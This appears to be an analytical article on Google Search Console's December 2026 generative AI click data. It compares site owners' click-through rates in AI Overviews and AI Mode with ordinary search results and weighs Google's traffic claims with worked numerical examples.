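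A small test supports the first two rows. *Google Search Console AI Overviews click tracking* describes an experiment with 50 queries and two websites. People clicked links in the text, source cards at the side and cards at the bottom, and Search Console recorded all three types of click. It hid the query every time, even for broad searches, so website owners couldn't use the queries to identify these clicks.

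Linked terms are more awkward because they can lead to Google's own results pages. A Google spokesperson confirmed that Google had added such links to some words in AI Overviews and said that people found them helpful, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official*. Lily Ray found one overview with 31 of them. In 2025, SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking tools, found links to Google's organic results in 43% of the 141,507 AI Overviews it examined, Search Engine Journal reported. Google has changed its links several times since then, so the share may be different now.

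The generative AI report misses some visits that an AI answer helped to bring about. If someone reading an overview about compost clicks the linked word "nitrogen", a new page of Google results opens and no website gets a click. If the person then chooses a gardening site from the organic results, the site gets an ordinary click, although the overview led the person there. The report also includes visits that would have happened without an AI answer, such as when someone clicks a source card for a site whose organic result is just below.

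How Google counts clicks on Top Stories could matter a great deal to newspapers. Wilson-Beales points out that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the generative AI report includes clicks on Top Stories headlines when they appear inside an overview. If the report includes them, a newspaper might credit the AI answer with clicks on a familiar list of headlines.

Impressions are harder for a site owner to check by hand because, as Search Engine Roundtable observed, the same search can show different source cards a minute later. An owner who searches for a topic and doesn't find their site among the sources can't conclude that the recorded impressions are wrong.

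### How the release compares with the July requests

Of the three disclosures that Search Engine Journal had requested in July, Google made one. The table also includes data that the CMA required and that Southern had found missing:

| Data | Required by the CMA? | Mid-July 2026 | After the December 1 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features | Yes | Some sites | All sites |
| Clicks and click-through rate | Yes | No | Yes |
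| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Method behind the weekly total | No | No | No |
| Labels for visits from AI features | Yes | No | Not among the announced additions |
| Individual queries | No | No | No, but query groups are planned |

The first request was the most useful to site owners, who can now subtract their AI clicks from their total web clicks, which was impossible in July. Google includes the AI figures in the overall performance report, and Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* specifies that they come from its "Web" search type. If a gardening site gets 20,000 web clicks in a week and the generative AI report shows 1,200, the other 18,800 came from elsewhere in web search. Subtracting impressions this way could be misleading. When a site appears in both the AI Overview and the organic results, Search Console may count one impression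 in the site's overall total and one in the generative AI report. Subtracting would leave zero, even though the site also appeared in the organic results.

Google still hasn't explained how it calculates the weekly total. It might add up the clicks in every site's report, since under the new definitions that would produce the same kind of total. But the release doesn't show whether Google's total also includes clicks to YouTube, clicks on advertisements or clicks from Search Labs.

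The missing breakdown is the only omission the CMA explicitly allowed. Publishers who want the breakdown would have to persuade the regulator to reopen the question, which is possible because the CMA must keep the order under review.

### From one site's clicks to a worldwide total

Site owners can use the new data to see whether AI search sends many clicks to their own sites, but not to check whether Google's claim is true. Two billion clicks a week, spread evenly over the 100 million websites that Fox mentioned in 2020, would be 20 clicks per site. But a few large sites probably get most of the clicks, so Google's total could be correct even if millions of owners find only two or three a week in their reports, or none.

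Site owners could prove the claim without estimates if their pooled data showed more than 2 billion AI clicks a week, but that would take more than 400,000 sites averaging 5,000 clicks each. Owners with a smaller pool would have to estimate the rest. Suppose 10,000 sites report a total of 40 million AI clicks a week. The worldwide total would be 4 billion if those sites receive 1% of all AI clicks, but only 1 billion if they receive 4%, which would make Google's claim false. Nobody outside Google knows the percentage, and the owners who volunteer are likely to be those who already follow search closely.

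A representative sample of sites would be more useful for estimating what share of Google's clicks comes from AI features. Each owner can now calculate that share only for their own site. With an overall estimate, outsiders could check whether Google's weekly and daily figures are consistent, although "billions" is so vague that almost any share would make them consistent.

Site owners would have to export the AI figures for such a sample by hand, because the figures aren't available through the Search Console API, which other software uses to fetch data, Wilson-Beales reported. In the exported files, Google writes a zero wherever the report has no value to show, so a researcher who averages the files without checking could treat missing data as real zeros.

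Pooling the reports wouldn't measure the net effect, either, because some readers who click in AI features might otherwise arrive through organic results. A site owner could test this by opting out for a few weeks and comparing total clicks from Google before and after. Once Google offers the page-level control in 2027, a large site could opt out a random half of its pages and compare them with the rest over the same weeks, which would remove much of the effect of news and seasons.

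Even that experiment would measure only what a site gains or loses by being among an AI Overview's sources. Publishers have been asking the broader question of whether AI Overviews reduce their traffic. When a recipe site opts out, Google can still answer the searcher's question with material from other recipe sites, whereas Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed the AI Overview altogether. A site could lose clicks by opting out and still have had more visitors before AI Overviews existed.

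## What site owners found in the first click data

Abu-Fadel reported that some publishers were waiting for click data before trying Google's opt-out. Cyrus Shepard, who writes the search marketing newsletter Zyppy Signal, instead used the opt-out to estimate the missing data. He took his site out of Google's AI features for 28 days, put it back and compared the click totals. He estimated that AI features had been sending the site about 21% of its clicks from Google, Southern reported on November 9, 2026.

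### One site leaves the AI features

Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the site got 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day before the test, about a tenth of all its impressions in Search. The AI impressions fell to zero within an hour after he opted out and came back almost as fast when he opted in again. The site kept its ordinary listings, and Google says the opt-out doesn't affect ranking outside the AI features. Shepard confirmed to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, that AI Overviews still appeared for the same searches, without links to the site.

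At the time, Search Console combined clicks from AI links and ordinary results into one total. During the 28 days without AI links, every click had to come from an ordinary result, so Shepard could calculate a click-through rate for those results alone. He could then use that rate to estimate how many clicks ordinary results brought in the other periods and attribute the rest to AI links.

In an example calculation with invented round numbers close to his, the site gets 200,000 impressions in four weeks, 20,000 of them in AI features, and 800 clicks in all. While it is opted out, its ordinary results have a CTR of 0.35%.

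expected ordinary clicks = 180,000 × 0.35% = 630

clicks from AI links = 800 − 630 = 170

AI search brought about a tenth of the site's impressions and 21% of its clicks. Its click-through rate (CTR) works out to 0.85%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. Shepard estimated the AI CTR at about 0.9%, with a range of 0.7% to 1.1%.

The 0.35% is the weak point. If something unrelated to the test had raised the ordinary rate by a tenth during those 28 days, the same arithmetic would put the AI share at 13%. Shepard told Schwartz that the site's average position did improve overall during that time, because of a couple of new posts and searches for the site's name. He had no second site that stayed in the AI features for comparison, so he couldn't separate such changes from the effect of opting out.

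Shepard also found that the site's ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks while it was in the AI features, mostly on the pages that appeared there most often. He calls this a halo effect and suggests that people trust a site more when they see it twice on one results page. The increase gives no sign that AI links were taking clicks from the site's ordinary results. Including it brings his total for AI search to 23%.

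I'd put little weight on the halo estimate. Using the round numbers above, 2.3% of 630 clicks is about 14 clicks in four weeks, while a count of 630 would typically vary by about 25 through chance alone. Shepard also attributes to AI links any clicks that the ordinary results can't account for, so any click he assigns to the halo has to be subtracted from the AI links' total.

The 21% is harder to attribute to chance, but it describes one small site whose owner had worked to get links in AI answers. Shepard says so and warns other owners not to assume they would see the same. Since December 1 he has been able to compare his estimate with Google's count for the weeks the new report covers.

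### Ten sites and one very large one

On the day Google released the click data, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported a check of ten sites. Their combined click-through rate (CTR) from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half their rate in web search. Shepard had estimated the opposite for his own site.

A combined click-through rate for ten sites can depend heavily on the largest of them. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026) collected figures from about ten sites, not necessarily the same ones, which together had 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 clicks. Their combined rate was 0.15%, but individual sites' rates ran from 0.09% to 4.74%, and half of the sites were at 1% or more.

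One site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, with a click-through rate (CTR) of about 0.11%. The other sites together had about 12 million impressions and 79,000 clicks, a pooled CTR of about 0.66%, which is more than four times the rate with that site included.

The 0.15% would also be hard to reconcile with Google's weekly total if it held everywhere. At that rate, 2 billion clicks a week would take about 1.3 trillion impressions, or more than 500 for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews in a month. People in Agarwal and Sen's experiment saw an overview on roughly 20 searches a week, so each overview would have to show them links to more than 25 sites. At a CTR of 1%, four sites per overview would be enough. This is only a rough check, because it leaves out AI Mode and assumes that the rest of the world searches about as much as those Americans did. Still,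 if Google's figure is right, the worldwide rate is probably well above 0.15%.

Schwartz's own site had a click-through rate of 0.7% in AI features, compared with 0.4% in Search overall. He saw the same pattern at many similar sites and the reverse at others. When he polled people who work in search, somewhat more reported a lower rate in AI features than a higher one. The respondents were self-selected, but the split is at least evidence that neither result is rare.

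### Publishers, small businesses and the people who advise them

Wilson-Beales found that, on the publisher sites he looked at, the click-through rate (CTR) from AI features was usually below the site's overall rate. On the typical site, AI features brought what he calls a noticeable minority of web clicks. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site while CTR fell on most of them. Clicks may still have grown because there were more impressions.

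On two of the sites, he took the pages with the most AI clicks and split them by age. Recent articles had a higher AI CTR than older ones. He found the same pattern in ordinary Search, so the difference may have more to do with news than with AI.

The gap was much wider in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. For most of the sites, AI features accounted for a large share of visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of clicks. People may be reading the summary without clicking, or Google may be adding AI to stories that wouldn't have drawn many clicks anyway. Google's weekly figure probably leaves out these Discover clicks.

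Small businesses at the other end of the web got very different results. Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, compared rates for five clients of the marketing agency BlakSheep Creative from September 5 to December 4:

| Client | CTR in AI features | CTR in Google Search overall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vehicle title and registration service | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Trash can cleaning company | 2.4% | 1.52% |
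| Bail bonds company | 1.8% | 1.05% |
| Commercial cleaning company | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| Portable storage company | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The title service got 1,710 clicks from AI features in three months, about half of all its clicks from Google. Its AI links do well because people who want a company to handle a car title transfer still have to go to one, even if an AI answer explains the process. Someone who reads an AI summary of the day's news, by contrast, may have no need to click through to a news site.

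But the comparison covers only the five sites with enough AI traffic, which favours sites where people click AI links. A client with thousands of AI impressions and hardly any clicks might have been left out.

The shares at Shepard's site (21%) and the title service (half) are both far above the roughly 2% that the randomised experiment implies for links in AI Overviews. Part of the difference could be real, since the new reports include AI Mode and Google added more links after the experiment ended. But people are also more likely to write about a site that gets a large share of its clicks from AI than about one that gets 1%.

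Most of these analysts have something to sell to site owners. BlakSheep Creative published its figures on a page that offers a free "AI Click Check" and a sales call. Schwartz runs a web services firm as well as his news site, and Wilson-Beales offers paid subscriptions to a newsletter for publishers. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, used her own data in *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (Haynes, 2026) to advise owners on using the reports. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but an agency that helps clients get into AI answers has a reason to choose examples where being there helped, and outsiders can't check the Search Console accounts for examples it left out.

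The largest sample also comes from an agency, Siege Media, which sells content marketing and help with appearing in AI answers. *Google AI CTR Benchmarks [143-Site Study]* (Mankle, 2026) analyses click data from 143 sites by industry and page type. One unusual site affects the results less in a sample of that size than in a sample of five or ten. But the sample includes only sites whose data an agency could get, and adding more sites chosen that way wouldn't make it representative of the web.

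### The same pages, compared

A result published on December 7 partly reconciles the others. *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI CTR was lower than regular CTR across whole sites, but on the same pages it was higher for every page type except homepages. The figures probably come from Siege Media's study, published four days earlier, which included a breakdown by page type.

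Both halves of that can be true because AI features and ordinary results show a different mix of pages. Take an invented site with a homepage and a lot of articles:

| | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary clicks | Ordinary CTR | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI CTR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Homepage | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Articles | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 50,000 | 750 | 1.5% |
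| Whole site | 100,000 | 3,900 | 3.9% | 51,000 | 850 | 1.7% |

Articles have a higher click-through rate in AI features (1.5%) than in ordinary results (1%), but the site's overall rate is less than half as high in AI features because the homepage makes up only 2% of impressions there. In ordinary results, the homepage makes up a tenth of impressions and supplies three quarters of the clicks, since many people who see it have searched for the company by name and already intend to click.

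The mix of pages is enough to cause the reversal, even without the homepage's lower rate in AI features. If the homepage had a 30% rate there too, the site's AI CTR would rise only to about 2.1%, still well short of 3.9%.

The comparison by page is the better one for an owner who wants to know whether AI links work for a given article. It is also about as close as anyone outside Google has come to testing Reid's 2024 claim that a page gets more clicks from a link in an AI Overview than it would as an ordinary listing for the same query. It falls short of a real test because a page can appear for different queries in AI answers and in ordinary results. An article on removing rust might appear in AI answers to detailed questions about a rusty bicycle, and in ordinary results for the single word "rust". Owners can't match the queries because Google doesn't show the individual ones behind AI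 impressions.

Some of the AI links' lead in click-through rate on the same pages also comes from Google's counting rules, which record an impression for a link in an AI Overview only once the link comes into view. The clicks are therefore divided by fewer impressions.

### Google's 50% statement

Google published its own comparison with the December release. According to the announcement, as quoted by Sanchez, 50% of the sites that get daily impressions in Google's AI features have a higher CTR from those features than from Search overall. Wilson-Beales found that most of his publisher sites did not have a higher CTR from the AI features, but he added that they weren't a fair sample and that he wasn't saying Google was wrong.

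The statement counts sites, and each site counts once, whatever its size. A pooled CTR counts impressions, so large sites dominate it. Suppose six sites all have a CTR of 3% in Search overall:

| | AI impressions per site | AI CTR | AI clicks per site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three small sites | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Three large sites | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

Half of the sites do better in AI features, exactly as Google says. Together, the six have 30,120 AI clicks from 3,003,000 impressions:

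pooled AI CTR = 30,120 ÷ 3,003,000 = 1.0%

That is a third of their rate in Search overall. Google's statement is therefore compatible with the ten-site check, Schwartz's 0.15%, and the five small businesses that all did better in AI features.

The finding is also weaker than it may sound. If 50% of sites have a higher rate in AI features than overall, the other 50% have a lower or equal one. Chance would produce a result near 50% if AI links and other links performed equally well everywhere, because random variation would put some sites a little above their overall rate and others roughly as far below. The count ignores the size of the difference, so a site with 1.01% in AI features and 1% overall counts as much as one with 4% and 1%.

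"Search overall" is an awkward baseline for the AI features because it includes them. When a site appears in both the overview and the organic results, Search Console may count a single impression in the overall total but add up the clicks from both places. If this happens 100 times and each of the two links gets two clicks, the AI CTR is 2% and the overall CTR is 4%, although the links did equally well. This makes AI features look worse, while the rule about links coming into view makes them look better. Without the underlying data, nobody can tell which effect is larger across all the sites Google counted.

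Google's second statistic was that nearly a third of clicks from AI features in Search take people to a site they hadn't visited from Search in the past year. This may be evidence that AI answers help people discover websites, but Google would need to give the same figure for ordinary results to show it, because people click on unfamiliar sites there too. The rest of the clicks went to sites the person had already reached through Search within the year, and at least some of those visits would probably have happened without an AI answer.

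### Displaced clicks and Top Stories

Site owners can't tell from the report whether AI answers bring them more clicks than they take away. When a searcher reads an AI answer instead of visiting a recipe site they would once have clicked on, the site's report shows at most one more impression. Owners also can't compare their current clicks with those from before AI answers, because the click history in the December report covered only about three months, according to Sanchez.

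Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers treat their AI clicks as the traffic they could lose by opting out. They wouldn't lose all of it, since some readers would still arrive through ordinary results, and they might win back others who now stop at the AI answer. In these analyses, only Shepard tried to measure what happens when a site opts out.

News sites also can't tell from Google's help pages whether clicks on Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews count as AI clicks. Southern (2026) reported in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that by August, Google was placing Top Stories inside some overviews. Wilson-Beales cites July figures from NewzDash, which tracks news results, showing that for trending topics in the UK, a sizeable minority of Top Stories blocks appeared inside the overview.

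Including Top Stories headlines in the AI figures could change what a publisher concludes. A newspaper with 10,000 AI impressions and 300 AI clicks would have a healthy click-through rate of 3%. But if 2,000 of the impressions and 220 of the clicks came from Top Stories headlines, the links that credit the newspaper as a source would have received only 80 clicks from 8,000 impressions, or 1%. Wilson-Beales advises publishers to take ten stories with strong AI click-through rates, search for their topics while the stories are live and save screenshots of where the links appear. He admits that the screenshots won't settle how Google counts the clicks, but a newsroom could at least use them to judge whether it has reason to worry.
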